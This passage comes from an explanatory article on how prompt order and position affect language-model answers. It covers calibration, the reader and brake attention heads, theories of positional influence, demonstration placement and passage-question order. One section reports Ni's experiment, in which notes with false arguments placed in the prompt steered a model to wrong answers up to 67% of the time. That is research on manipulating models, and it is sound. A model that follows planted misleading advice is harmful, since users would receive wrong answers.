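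Normalised calibration did worse than no correction on the two datasets with the fewest classes. On one, a news dataset with four topics, it lowered the score from 83.8 to 78.0. Five demonstrations were enough to show every label in these tasks, so the prompt already gave the model the possible answers. The largest gains came on datasets with 14 to 150 classes, where the prompt included only a few of the labels.

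### Errors that no correction can fix

No reference point helps when the log-odds don't separate the inputs, as in Guo and Yuan's nine remaining conditions, or when they rank the inputs in the wrong order.

All these methods also need the label probabilities, which some companies don't provide for their models. Others may provide only some of them. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that OpenAI's interface typically gives probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens. For a task with 150 classes, most of the labels could be missing. Bhatt and Ivanova suggest estimating the probabilities by sampling many answers instead, but expect this to be less precise.

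Contextual calibration equalises scores across a fixed set of labels, which open-ended answers don't have. In *Self-Improving In-Context Learning*, Saglam and Kalogerias (2026) used a benchmark of twelve tasks, including copying text and inferring rules from examples. They could run contextual calibration and PMI scoring on only two of the tasks, which make up 400 of the 2,040 items.

Applying a correction while the model writes its answer is difficult too. Guo and Yuan tried this with three diffusion models in 96 conditions and repaired four, though not all 96 had collapsed in the first place. In one condition, the share of answers that matched neither label rose from 1% to 23%.

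Saglam and Kalogerias change the prompt's embeddings instead of the model's output. Embeddings are the lists of numbers that represent tokens when they enter the model. The method makes many small changes to these numbers and keeps those that help the model predict the answers in the demonstrations. It doesn't need a set of labels, so it also works for open-ended tasks. On one task about text formats, it raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 17% to 36% and Llama 3.1 8B's from 7% to 17%, but Gemma 2 2B's stayed at 7%. Accuracy on two other tasks, completing strings and looking up entries in a dictionary, didn't change for any of the three models. The method also requires direct access to the embeddings, which users of hosted models such as GPT-5 don't have.

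## Why does position matter inside a transformer?

Position affects a transformer's output in two largely separate ways. During training, a model develops parts that look up labels in the prompt. Some of these push the output towards the most recent label and others push it away, so they affect which label the model favours. The network's design also lets text at some positions change the output more than text at others, in whatever direction, even before any training.

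### How a model looks up a label

Each layer of a transformer runs several attention steps in parallel, called heads, each with its own weights. Gao and Gao traced which heads do what in three open base models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, mainly Qwen3-4B. Many of their prompts paired short sentences with invented labels, such as "foo" for pleasant experiences and "bar" for unpleasant ones, so the model could learn what the labels meant only from the demonstrations.

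Suppose one demonstration gives the label "bar" to "The soup was cold and the waiter rude". The lookup then works roughly as follows:

1. The representation of the token "bar" records which label it is.
2. In the middle layers, about twenty heads add the class of the preceding sentence to that representation, which now holds both a label and the class it belongs to.
3. At the end of the prompt, other heads compute the class of the new sentence. In Qwen3-4B, two heads do about 40% of this work.
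4. In the upper layers, about ninety "reader" heads compare this class with the classes stored at the label tokens. They attend most to the labels whose class matches, and copy them.
5. The last layers turn the copied labels into probabilities for the next token.

Gao and Gao measure the result as the natural logarithm of the correct label's probability minus the natural logarithm of the other label's probability. With two labels, this is the log-odds of the correct one, in nats. A gain of one nat multiplies the ratio of the correct label's probability to the other's by about 2.7, which would raise the correct label from 50% to 73%.

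Researchers tested whether a label token stores both the label and the class of the sentence before it. They built pairs of prompts that differed only in a sentence or in the labels, then copied internal activations from one prompt into the other. In attention, activations called keys determine which tokens a head reads from, and activations called values determine what it copies from them. When the two prompts had opposite labels, copying the values used by eight strong reader heads moved the answer 2.16 nats towards the other label, while copying the keys moved it slightly in the opposite direction. When one sentence came from the opposite class, copying the keys moved the answer by 0.55 nats and copying the values had almost no effect. So the values store the label, and the keys store the sentence's class.

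The lookup depends on labels being repeated in the prompt. With one demonstration per class, the model found the right label about 20% of the time, compared with 96% for six per class. When no label repeats, the reader heads mostly attend to the first token instead. One of them put 91% of its attention there, compared with 21% when labels were repeated. A head's attention weights must add up to one, so a head with nothing to copy still has to attend somewhere, which makes heavy attention to the first token poor evidence that its content is useful.

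### What disabling a head can show

A head that attends to the matching labels may still have no effect on the answer, because later layers may not use its output. Gao and Gao tested this by disabling heads, replacing each head's output with its average over many prompts. This removed information about the current prompt but still gave later layers a typical input. They selected the heads on one set of prompts and tested them on another, and also disabled the same number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers.

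Disabling twenty reader heads lowered the correct label's lead by 0.74 nats, while disabling twenty random heads changed it by 0.02. This is good evidence that the model relies on the reader heads. No single reader head accounted for more than 0.09 nats, so a researcher who disabled heads one at a time could easily have concluded that none of them mattered.

### Heads that push against the latest label

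The reader heads attend more to late demonstrations. Their attention scores rise by 0.5 to 0.85 nats from the first label in the prompt to the last, so the last label gets about 1.6 to 2.3 times as much attention as the first, other things being equal. A single reader head typically scores labels of the matching class only 0.2 to 0.4 nats higher than other labels, so it may attend more to a recent label of the wrong class than to an early label of the right one.

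About 24 other heads, which Gao and Gao call brakes, counter this tendency by lowering the probability of the label the model has just seen. With all of them disabled, Qwen3-4B preferred whichever label came last, the same recency bias that Zhao and colleagues found in GPT-3.

Disabling the brakes also raised the correct label's average lead by 1.39 nats, nearly tripling it, while disabling 24 random heads raised it by only 0.22. Although the brakes guard against bias, they probably also reduce the correct label's lead, because they push against the labels that the readers are copying, and those labels are usually correct. The recency bias itself barely affects this average, since a push towards the last label raises the lead when that label is right and lowers it when it is wrong.

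With all heads working, shuffling twelve demonstrations left the average lead unchanged, but it changed the lead by more than a nat in half of the prompts. The average lead was only about 0.7 nats, or a 67% probability for the correct label. Losing one nat would reduce that to 43% and reverse the answer. The brakes remove the effect of order on average, but many individual answers still depend on it.

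The balance between readers and brakes could help explain why studies of newer models have found conflicting results on recency bias. In Qwen3-4B, the effect of order changed direction between prompts with six demonstrations and prompts with twelve. A model will favour the last label if its readers are slightly stronger and avoid it if its brakes are stronger. The models in Tan and colleagues' experiments tended to avoid it. Gao and Gao didn't trace the heads of those models or of GPT-3, so this is only a plausible explanation.

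Other models distribute the order effect differently across their heads. In Llama-3.2-3B, disabling 24 brakes together raised the lead by 1.90 nats, but no single head that Gao and Gao tested there changed it by more than 0.12. In SmolLM3-3B, three heads account for most of the order effect. Readers and brakes also appear in Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters.

It isn't clear how training produces the brakes. Gao and Gao trained Qwen3-4B further on prompts with many demonstrations, where recency bias lowers accuracy, and expected the brakes to grow stronger. After 400 training steps, the brakes were no stronger than after the same training on short prompts.

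These experiments used short sentences, mostly two classes and usually no more than twelve demonstrations. With meaningful labels such as "animal" and "food", only about half of the correct label's lead came from the demonstrations. The other half came from what the words mean, mostly through parts of the network outside this circuit. So a film-review prompt with the labels "Positive" and "Negative" probably depends only partly on the lookup.

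### Why early tokens have more routes to the output

The second mechanism works without specialised heads. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, derive it from causal attention, which never passes information from later tokens to earlier ones. From the second layer on, the tokens a head attends to already contain information from earlier tokens, so information from an early token can reach the end of the prompt directly or through any of the tokens in between.

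Take the three tokens "Beautiful", "film" and the full stop, where the model predicts the next token from the full stop. In two layers, information from "Beautiful" can take three routes:

- It stays at "Beautiful" in the first layer and moves to the full stop in the second.
- It moves to "film", then to the full stop.
- It moves to the full stop and stays there.

"Film" has two routes, because its information can move in either the first or the second layer. The full stop has one, since its information can only stay where it is. The gap grows with every layer:

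| Layers | Beautiful | film | full stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| 10 | 55 | 10 | 1 |

In general, a token d places before the end has C(T − 1 + d, d) routes through T layers, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n.

The weight of a route is the product of the attention weights along it, so some routes carry more weight than others. In the simplest case, each token spreads its attention evenly over all the tokens it can draw on. "Beautiful" then has 61% of the influence on the full stop after two layers and 99.8% after ten.

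Wu and colleagues prove that in an attention-only network with bounded weights, the first token's share of influence approaches 100% as layers are added, regardless of the text. Softmax never produces an attention weight of exactly zero, so every layer moves at least a little influence to the first token. That influence can't move back, because the first token can attend only to itself.

Positional encodings, which tell attention where tokens stand, can counteract this. One common type, called ALiBi, lowers the attention score by a fixed amount m for every token of distance. Wu and colleagues calculate that influence then peaks at a distance of about

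t / (eᵐ − 1)

tokens before the end, where t is one less than the number of layers. With 25 layers and m = 0.1, the peak is about 230 tokens back. Adding layers moves it towards the start of the text, and a larger m moves it towards the end.

### How residual connections produce a U-shape

In real models, the first token doesn't have all the influence, partly because of residual connections. Each layer adds the output of attention to a token's existing representation instead of replacing it, so the last token can keep its own information without passing it through attention.

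Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, describe each layer as a weighted average:

new representation = (1 − λ) × old representation + λ × attention output

Here λ is the share that comes from attention. If λ is 1, there is no residual connection. The table applies this to the three tokens, again with evenly spread attention, and gives each token's share of the influence on the output:

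| Layers | λ | Beautiful | film | full stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 61.1% | 27.8% | 11.1% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 31.9% | 23.6% | 44.4% |
| 10 | 1 | 99.8% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| 10 | 0.5 | 90.5% | 7.8% | 1.7% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 30.4% | 19.4% | 50.2% |

With two layers and λ = 0.5, the first and last tokens both have more influence than the middle one, so a graph of influence by position is U-shaped. With ten layers and the same λ, the first token has almost all the influence, and the U shape returns only when λ is much smaller.

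Herasimchyk and colleagues prove a general version of this result, in which the outcome depends on the sum of λ over all layers. If the sum grows without limit as layers are added, the first token ends up with all the influence. If the sum stays finite, later tokens keep some influence.

They also prove that adding layers shifts influence towards the start of the text, while stronger residual connections and encodings that favour nearby tokens shift it towards the end. The proofs assume that later tokens attend, on the whole, to later positions, which was very nearly true of the average attention patterns in the models they checked.

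Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, shows that a U-shape exists before training. A new network has random weights, so nothing makes one token seem more relevant than another and attention is close to even. Without residual connections, the influence of a position x in a long text, where 0 is the start and 1 the end, is then

(ln(1/x))ᴴ⁻¹ / (H − 1)!

for a network with H layers. With one layer, influence is the same everywhere. With two layers, it is 4.6 near the start (at x = 0.01), 0.7 halfway through and zero at the end. Residual connections add a spike at the last token.

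Chowdhury compared this theory with measurements from an untrained 24-layer network, Qwen2-0.5B, on texts of 2,048 tokens. The predicted and measured influence ranked the positions almost identically, with a correlation of 0.99. Removing the model's rotary positional encoding, which rotates the vectors that attention compares, made almost no difference, because rotating random vectors only gives other random vectors. Training can give the vectors directions for which the rotation matters, so the encoding may still be important in a trained model.

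In Chowdhury's formula, the right arm of the U is only one token wide. In a film-review prompt, that token is the colon in the final "Sentiment:". The review just before it gets no benefit, so the U-shape of an untrained network gives little reason to put important text near the end. In the pretrained Qwen2-0.5B, training had widened the region of high influence to the last 10 to 15% of the tokens, enough to cover whole sentences.

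### How well do the theories match trained models?

Herasimchyk and colleagues measured how much each input token influences the next-token prediction in ten pretrained models with 3 to 176 billion parameters. They calculated how much a tiny change in each input token's embedding would change the probability of the predicted token. They averaged the results over many texts of 256 tokens and repeated this with three collections of texts.

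To compare the predicted profile with the measured one, they calculated how far influence would have to move, on average, to turn one into the other. They expressed this distance as a share of the text's length, with zero meaning a perfect prediction.

| Prediction | Average distance |
|---|---|
| Attention only (λ = 1) | 0.62 |
| Equal shares (λ = 0.5) | 0.60 |
| λ measured in each layer | 0.09 |

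The theory is off by about 23 of the 256 tokens. It beat both alternatives in all 30 combinations of model and text collection, but these are weak baselines because they put most of the influence near the first token. An alternative that gave every position the same influence would have been a harder test. With a second measure, which blanks out one token at a time, the theory's average distance was 0.10. The two measures differed by 0.06, so some of the remaining error may come from the measurements.

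Chowdhury objects that the argument is partly circular, because Herasimchyk and colleagues take λ from trained models. For the five models with rotary encodings, they also use the trained models' average attention patterns. For the other five, which use ALiBi, they ignore the content of the text and keep only the fixed distance penalty and the causal rule. The ALiBi predictions were about as good, with an average distance of 0.09 on one text collection, compared with 0.11 for the rotary models. The objection applies to λ but doesn't account for the match.

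An intervention provides stronger evidence. Herasimchyk and colleagues first used the theory to predict whether the first 26 and the last 26 tokens would gain or lose influence, then multiplied the output of attention by 0.8 or 1.2 in every layer of six models. All 24 predictions had the right direction, although four of the measured changes were too small to distinguish from zero. In a BLOOM model with 7 billion parameters, weakening attention reduced the influence of the first 26 tokens by 0.7 percentage points, compared with a predicted 1.2.

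These influence scores have no sign, so they show how much a token can change the output but not which answer it makes more likely. The brake heads, for example, can make the last label in a prompt very influential by lowering that label's probability. A U-shaped profile therefore can't explain why GPT-3 favoured the last label or why other models avoid it.

### Is the U-shape inevitable?

The theories are often connected with the "lost in the middle" effect, where models answer less accurately when the information they need is in the middle of a long prompt. Chowdhury concludes that this effect is a "structural inevitability" of deep models that generate text from left to right, but the proof only describes the influence of tokens in networks with random weights and nearly even attention. Attention in trained models is far from even.

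The shifts towards the start and the end are real tendencies, but they don't guarantee a U-shape. Herasimchyk and colleagues give a three-token counterexample in a network that has causal attention and residual connections and meets the assumption behind their proofs about those shifts. The last token directs 98% of its attention to the middle one, which directs 99% of its attention to itself. After a moderate amount of mixing, the middle token has 84% of the influence, the last has 14% and the first has 2%. Similar attention could arise in a trained model when a token in the middle is the one that matches a head's query.

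In Qwen2-0.5B, Chowdhury found that the most influential position had about 100 times the influence of the least influential before training, and about 1,000 times afterwards. Chowdhury takes this as a sign that ordinary training doesn't overcome the weakness in the middle. But the tenfold increase also shows that training has a large effect on how influence varies by position, and we can't tell from the comparison how much of the final U-shape was there from the start and how much the model learned from its training text. Chowdhury also followed a network during training, but only for 100 steps, or about 200,000 tokens, while language models train on billions or trillions.

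Experiments by Wu and colleagues suggest that training data affect which positions a transformer favours. They trained very small networks to label a query item from eight labelled items, at least one of which belonged to the same class as the query. When matching items could appear anywhere in the training sequences, deeper networks favoured early positions more strongly, as the theory predicts. A U-shape appeared only in networks with positional encodings, and only when the training data always placed a match at the first or last position. When the training data always placed a match in the middle, these networks learned to favour the middle. Natural text may affect large models in a similar way, since writers often put important points at the beginning or end, but Wu and colleagues leave this question open.

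Even a perfect account of how much each position influences a model's output wouldn't show how accurately the model retrieves information from that position. Herasimchyk and colleagues leave the link between influence and accuracy to future work. Chowdhury writes in the introduction that influence doesn't directly measure how well a model retrieves information, and that training might overcome the bias. The measured profiles are averages over ordinary text, in which most tokens in the middle have little bearing on the next word. When a user asks for a date that appears halfway through a contract, the tokens of that date can determine the answer even if tokens in that position usually have little influence.

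## Does recency bias mean that information placed last is used better?

Recency bias is a tendency to favour particular answers, and it can be strong without helping the model judge the input. It therefore doesn't show that a model uses information better when it comes at the end of a prompt. A late-position advantage is a different effect, in which the model is more accurate when the information it needs is near the end of the prompt than when it is earlier.

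Recency bias gives a plausible argument for putting the most important information last. GPT-3 tended to repeat answers from the end of its prompt, so late text seems to carry more weight in the output, and a model can't use information without giving it some weight.

### Who draws this inference

Microsoft's *Write more effective prompts*, a training page for developers who use OpenAI's models through the Azure cloud service, warns that recency bias can give text near the end of a prompt more influence on the output, and so suggests that "putting important information closer to the end of the prompt" may improve the response. The page cites no study. Visual Studio Magazine's *Complex AI Prompting* (2023) quotes more cautious guidance from Microsoft, which only advised developers to try repeating their instructions at the end and see what changed.

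Researchers have drawn a narrower version of this claim directly from the 2021 paper. *DivLog* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) cites it as the reason for putting the demonstration most similar to the test input last. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) also uses recency bias to discuss how to order demonstrations, and gives the same arrangement as an example.

The name "recency bias" causes some of the confusion. *How Good Are LLMs at Processing Tool Outputs?* (2025) gave models about 80,000 tokens of structured data and moved the record with the answer through eight positions. Models did better when the record came later, by between 5% (GPT-4o) and 75% (Mistral Large). The paper calls this recency bias, although it looks like an advantage for information placed late. It could also be recency bias in the 2021 sense, because a model that always copied from the last record would be right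 whenever that record held the answer. Telling the two apart would require checking which records the wrong answers came from.

### A stronger pull without better use

Suppose that a model gives every favourable review log-odds of +1 for Positive and every unfavourable one −1. It labels them all correctly. Now someone reorders the demonstrations so that the last label is Negative, which subtracts 1.5 from the log-odds of every review:

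| Review | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable | +1.0, Positive | −0.5, Negative |
| Unfavourable | −1.0, Negative | −2.5, Negative |
| Accuracy | 100% | 50% |

Favourable reviews still score 2 points higher than unfavourable ones, and a threshold of −1.5 would make every label correct again. The last demonstration now affects the model's answers much more, but the model has neither lost nor gained information about the reviews.

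The same pull can also raise accuracy. If the prompt already pushed every review 1.5 towards Positive, the model would label them all Positive and score 50%. Ending on a Negative demonstration would cancel the push and bring accuracy to 100%. The gap between the two kinds of review would still be 2, so the improvement wouldn't show that the model learns more from examples at the end.

A late-position advantage would change the gap between the average scores of favourable and unfavourable reviews. Suppose the reviews are full of slang and the prompt includes a glossary. Favourable reviews might average +0.2 and unfavourable ones −0.2 with the glossary at the start, but +1 and −1 with it at the end. If scores vary around these averages with a standard deviation of 1, the best possible threshold gives 58% accuracy in the first case and 84% in the second, a gain that no correction for label bias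 could produce.

*In-context Example Selection with Influences* (2023) built four-shot prompts from 100 examples of the CB task and estimated how much each example helped or hurt the 6.7-billion-parameter OPT model at each position. The spread of these estimates grew steadily from the first position to the last. This suggests that a later position magnifies an example's effect, whether helpful or harmful.

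### How to test for a late-position advantage

The 2021 experiments couldn't have detected an advantage to placing the review being classified last, because it always came last. Zhao and colleagues reordered the demonstrations before it. Each demonstration's review and label moved together, so changing which demonstration came last may have changed both the last demonstrated review and its label.

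A better test would keep the sequence of labels fixed and change only which demonstration fills each place. For other kinds of information, such as a glossary or a fact from a document, a test would need to meet these conditions:

- The model can't answer correctly without the information.
- Only the information moves, while the question, the instructions and the total length stay the same.
- The correct answers are evenly spread over the labels, so that a pull towards one label can't raise accuracy.
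- The researchers report how often the model gives each answer, as well as its accuracy.

Repeating the test with false information would also help. If false statements mislead the model more when they come last, then placing a statement last makes the model more likely to follow it whether or not it is true, which would explain some of the gain from true statements.

### Should the most similar demonstration come last?

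There is a stronger case for the narrower advice to put the most similar demonstration last, because a bias towards the last answer helps when that answer is likely to be right. Suppose the most similar demonstration has the correct label for 80% of inputs and the least similar has it for 60%. A model that ignored the input and always repeated the last label would score 80% with the most similar demonstration last and 60% with the least similar last.

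Xu and colleagues tested GPT-3 Curie on replacing the parts of computer log lines that vary, such as file names, with a wildcard. On logs from Mac computers, the model did better when the most similar of five demonstrations came last than when the order was reversed or random. They tested the effect of order only on this dataset. Choosing demonstrations at random instead of by similarity cut accuracy from 86.3% to 17.0%, so the model evidently depended on having a close match to copy.

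Recency bias may lead a model to copy the answer from the last demonstration even when an earlier one is more relevant. *What Makes Multimodal In-Context Learning Work?* (2024) tested a model on questions about images, using demonstrations chosen for their similarity to the new question. When the most similar one came last, the model often repeated its answer word for word. When the order was reversed, the model repeated the last answer less often, but still tended to copy recent answers over those from more similar demonstrations.

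With newer models, the order often makes no measurable difference. *TaskVICL* (2026) compared orders of the same four demonstrations on a Qwen model. Accuracy in two tests was 83.7% and 81.2% with the most similar demonstration last, and 84.4% and 81.4% with it first. The confidence intervals for both differences include zero. *Learning to Select In-Context Demonstration Preferred by Large Language Model* (2025) ranked demonstrations by its own measure of quality. Four scores differed by at most half a point between putting the best demonstration first and putting it last, and each order did better on two of them. Baek and colleagues found no benefit from putting similar demonstrations last in very long prompts.

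*D.Va* (2025) is an exception. Its method did better with the less informative demonstrations first than with the reverse order or a random one. The researchers suggest that this order helps the model understand the test input, which would be a different mechanism from the one the 2021 paper describes.

### Moving the demonstrations as a block

Cobbina and Zhou (2025), in *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt*, kept the order of the demonstrations fixed and moved all of them together. Chat models usually receive a system prompt, where a developer puts general instructions, followed by the user's message. The same five demonstrations went in one of four places:

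1. at the start of the system prompt, before the instructions;
2. at the end of the system prompt, after the instructions;
3. at the start of the user's message, before the question;
4. at the end of the user's message, after the question.

They tested ten open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on eight tasks, and concluded that demonstrations at the start of the prompt give the most accurate and stable answers. The table averages their detailed results over the ten models. The scores are accuracy for the first four tasks, exact matches for SQuAD (a reading test), and measures of word overlap with a reference answer for the last three.

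| Task | Start of system prompt | End of system prompt | Before question | After question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, topics | 80.4 | 80.5 | 79.6 | 77.3 |
| MNLI, inference | 34.1 | 34.0 | 33.3 | 33.0 |
| ARC, science | 79.5 | 81.0 | 79.7 | 74.0 |
| MMLU, exams | 68.9 | 69.5 | 68.7 | 45.2 |
| SQuAD, reading | 62.7 | 62.7 | 61.4 | 46.7 |
| GSM8K, mathematics | 29.2 | 34.7 | 35.2 | 31.7 |
| CNN/DailyMail, summaries | 24.7 | 24.4 | 24.5 | 17.6 |
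| XSum, summaries | 19.8 | 21.9 | 22.7 | 14.7 |

These averages support the weaker conclusion that demonstrations usually work better before the question than after it, and that their exact position before it matters little. On MMLU, Cobbina and Zhou found no significant difference between the first three positions, but the last was significantly worse than each of the others. We can't learn much about placement from the MNLI scores, because they are about what guessing among three possible answers would produce.

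On GSM8K and XSum, demonstrations clearly worked worst at the start of the prompt, out of the three positions before the question. All ten models scored higher on GSM8K with the demonstrations directly before the question than at the start. On XSum, eight scored higher and two scored the same. This is weak evidence for late placement, because only a few sentences of instructions separate the two positions, and the order of instructions and demonstrations may matter more here than closeness to the end.

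The fourth place is a poor test of position because it changes the task. The prompt ends with a solved example instead of the question, and the template adds the words "Answer this question". Cohere's 8-billion-parameter model scored 93% on MMLU with the demonstrations before the question and 5% with them after it. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so a lack of information can't alone explain the 5%. The model probably responded to the wrong part of the prompt or gave answers that the scoring program couldn't match to an option. Qwen 72B, the largest model, scored 81% and 82% in the same two conditions.

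Placing the demonstrations after the question instead of directly before it also changed many individual answers, up to 45.5% of them for Qwen 1.5B on AG News.

Llama-3 70B on GSM8K is the most striking exception. It scored between 5.8 and 12.1 in the three conditions with the demonstrations before the question, and 41.9 with them after it. The much smaller Qwen 1.5B scored 13.5 with the demonstrations directly before the question, which suggests that Llama's low scores came from a problem with the form of its answers rather than an inability to do the mathematics. The score measures shared wording, so an unusual way of writing the solution could lower it.

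Cobbina and Zhou report gains of up to 6 points in their abstract, but in their introduction they write that moving the demonstrations can change accuracy by up to 20%, and later by up to 50 percentage points. Cohere's fall on MMLU is larger than any of these. The average loss on that task from putting the demonstrations after the question is about 24 points in one of their tables and 18 to 21 in another. All of these larger figures depend on the fourth place, so they provide little evidence about whether a model uses late information better.

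### Moving a piece of advice

Ni (2026), in *Position Matters More Than Channel*, placed a short note at different points around a multiple-choice question and found that the effect of position depended on what the note contained. The test used Qwen3.5-27B and 300 questions that the model had answered correctly in all seven trial runs. Each note recommended the wrong option that the model was most likely to choose. Some notes only made a claim, such as "The answer is B", while others added a persuasive but false argument.

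The note stood at the end of the system prompt, directly before the question, or after the answer options. The model then wrote a few sentences of reasoning and gave its answer. Without a note, it got 0.9% of the questions wrong. With one, the error rates were as follows:

| Note | End of system prompt | Before question | After options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 10.9% | 14.3% | 21.7% |
| Claim with false argument | 61.7% | 67.2% | 40.4% |

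In almost every error, the model chose the option that the note recommended, so the table shows how often it followed the advice. A bare claim influenced the model most when it was placed late in the prompt, while an argued claim influenced it least there. Based on recency bias, we would expect both kinds of claim to have more influence when placed late.

A bare claim resembles the last label in a few-shot prompt because it gives an answer without supporting it. An argument has content that the model can compare with the question. Causal attention might explain why arguments work better early, because the model can use an argument while processing the question and options only if the argument comes before them. Ni doesn't test this, and even if the argument came last, the model could still draw on both the argument and the question when it wrote its reasoning.

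The pattern held for all three people the notes were attributed to, and for both confident and hesitant wording. A second version of the prompt, which Ni finalized before seeing any of its results, gave a similar pattern for arguments, with error rates of 61.5% when the argument came before the question and 37.4% when it came after the options. For bare claims, the difference was much smaller, with 12.5% before the question and 15.0% after the options. The effect of placing a bare claim late therefore seems to depend more on the exact wording.

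Another part of the experiment comes closer to testing how well the model uses helpful information. Ni gave the model correct advice with a correct explanation for 100 questions that it answered correctly only some of the time. Without advice, it got 14.8% of these wrong. With the correct explanation, it made no errors in any of the three positions. The explanation clearly helped, but with no errors in any position, the result can't show whether one position is better. Detecting a difference would require explanations that the model sometimes fails to use.

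Ni tested only one model on one set of questions, and models differ greatly in how readily they accept advice. In an earlier study that Ni cites, a note from a "verified source" reversed 45% of the correct answers from the model Ni tested, but under 1% of those from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The position of such notes could hardly affect a model that almost never follows them.

### What the 2021 paper supports

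The 2021 paper supports advice about labels. If a prompt ends with several demonstrations of the same class, the model may favour that class, though some newer models avoid it instead. A user can check for this by counting how often the model gives each answer on a balanced set of inputs, then mix the labels or correct the probabilities.

Calibrate Before Use doesn't support moving a contract, a key fact or an instruction to the end of a prompt. Doing so may still help, but showing that would take experiments that move such material. Recency bias could even be a reason for caution, because a model that tends to repeat the answer it has just read may repeat an unchecked answer placed at the end of the prompt.

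## Should the question come before or after the material?

When a model answers without reasoning first, it usually does better if the question follows the material it refers to. The main cause seems to be that a model reading from left to right can use earlier text to interpret later text, but not the reverse, so the effect has little to do with recency bias. Where a fact appears within the material is a separate issue.

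### Passage first or question first

*Lost in the Prompt Order* (Ok and Lee, 2026) tested 21 open models, with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions about short passages. One version of each prompt put the passage before the question and its four options, and the other put it after them. Average accuracy was 69.3% with the passage first and 54.5% with it last.

| Test | Passage first | Passage last | Passage last, options repeated after it |
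|---|---|---|---|
| LogiQA, logic puzzles | 39.1 | 32.9 | 35.6 |
| SciQ, science | 94.2 | 86.9 | 91.8 |
| RACE-M, middle-school English exams | 74.3 | 49.6 | 63.6 |
| RACE-H, high-school English exams | 69.5 | 48.8 | 59.7 |

Every model did better on average with the passage first, by 10.0 to 18.6 points. Ok and Lee conclude that the gap grows with the length of the passage, but RACE-H has longer passages than RACE-M and a smaller gap. The two tests with short passages also leave less room for a difference, because models can answer many SciQ questions from general knowledge, and on LogiQA they score not far above the 25% expected from guessing in either order.

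The same pattern appeared in a larger commercial model and in tasks without answer options. With reasoning off, Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored 87.4% when the passage came first and 75.5% when it came last. Ok and Lee also gave ten smaller models a question and five passages, only one of which contained the answer. Putting the question after the passages instead of before them raised the score by 15.1 points on a 100-point measure of word overlap with the correct answer.

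### Three possible explanations

Ok and Lee considered whether the models had too little training on prompts that put the passage last, failed to retain the options while processing the passage, or were limited by causal attention.

Instruction tuning is unlikely to be the cause of the gap. If it had taught the models to expect the passage first, tuned models should have a larger gap than their base versions, but in nine matched pairs the average gap was 14.7 points for the base models and 14.1 for the tuned ones. Five demonstrations in the passage-last format also raised accuracy in that format by only 3.1 points. Pretraining could still be the cause, since both models in each pair share it and exams on the web usually print a passage before the questions about it.

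Ok and Lee tested for forgetting by asking the models to repeat each option word for word. The models succeeded 94.7% of the time with the passage last and 93.5% with it first, so they still had access to the options.

To test the role of causal attention, Ok and Lee compared different types of models. They report almost no gap between the two orders for encoder models such as BERT, in which every token can draw on every other token. This is poor evidence, because those models scored only 21% to 24%, and a model that is guessing will do equally badly in both orders. Flan-T5, which also reads the whole prompt in both directions, is a better comparison because its four versions scored between 49% and 77%. Their average gap was 2.3 points. Dream, a diffusion language model with 7 billion parameters, had a gap close to zero.

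FalconMamba-7B had a gap of 18.5 points even though it doesn't use attention. It processes text from left to right and carries forward a running summary. This suggests that the gap comes from left-to-right processing in general, of which causal attention is the most common form.

### Why an option can't reflect a passage that comes later

In a left-to-right model, later text never changes the representation of an earlier token. Suppose a passage says a shop closes at six, and option C is "At six". If the passage comes first, the representation of "At six" can include the fact that it matches the passage. If the passage comes last, the representation depends only on the question and the options, so it would be the same if the passage said the shop closed at nine.

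The model can still find the right answer, because the last token of the prompt can draw on both the passage and the options. Ok and Lee argue that this leaves the whole comparison to the final step, which has to work with options that contain no information about the passage.

The argument is incomplete, because left-to-right reading also has a drawback when the passage comes first. The model then has to read the passage without knowing the question. When the passage comes last, its tokens can draw on the question and the options, so the model could in principle recognise "closes at six" as support for option C while reading it. Left-to-right reading alone therefore doesn't predict which order will be better. The experiments show that models make better use of options that follow a passage than of a passage that follows options. The models may have learned this from text in which the options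 usually come last, in which case familiarity and left-to-right reading would both be part of the cause.

Ok and Lee also estimated how much of the total influence on the answer came from the passage. It was 80% with the passage first and 34% with the passage last, even though the last position is closest to the answer. With the passage last, accuracy was almost the same as when they removed the passage altogether.

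### Blocking and restoring the connection

To test the explanation more directly, Ok and Lee kept the passage first but prevented the model from using it when processing the options. Average accuracy fell by 26.8 points to 42.5%, below the 54.5% for prompts with the passage last.

That is a larger loss than the explanation predicts, and the excess comes from the Qwen models, which lost 40 points on average. Qwen2.5-3B fell to 24.5% on SciQ, even though it scored 93% with the passage last. Blocking the connection probably disrupted these models in other ways too. The Llama and Gemma models provide better evidence. They lost 12.6 and 11.5 points, close to the 13.1 and 14.4 points they lost when the passage came last. These averages come from the results for individual models and don't match the main text, where Ok and Lee give losses of 25 to 28 points for all three families.

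They also tried the reverse, copying the options' representations from the passage-first run of each prompt into the passage-last run. This raised accuracy by 6.0 points on average, but the effect varied widely. Qwen3-4B regained 16.6 of the 18.1 points it had lost, while the six Llama models got about one point worse on average.

Users can get a similar benefit by repeating the options after the passage, so that the model can use the passage when it processes the second copy. This raised accuracy by 8.2 points, closing more than half of the gap.

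Step-by-step reasoning helps for the same reason, because the model writes its reasoning after it has read everything. It reduced the gap from 14.7 to 7.5 points in the 21 open models, and from 11.8 to 2.0 in Gemini 3 Flash. The result for the open models is hard to interpret, because their accuracy with the passage first was only 58.1% with reasoning and 69.3% without it. Ok and Lee scored the reasoning runs by reading the answer from the generated text. If some answers were unreadable, this would lower accuracy in both orders and shrink the gap even if reasoning had not helped.

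Label bias may account for part of the original gap. Moving the passage to the end lowered accuracy by about 20 points when the correct answer was A, B or C, but by only 9.9 when it was D. Ok and Lee suggest that option D suffers less because it is closest to the passage. But the passage comes after all the options, so the models can't use it when processing any of them, however close it is. The models may instead tend to choose D when they are unsure, which would reduce the drop when D is correct. Counting how often they answered D in each order would help distinguish the two explanations.

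### Repeating the whole prompt

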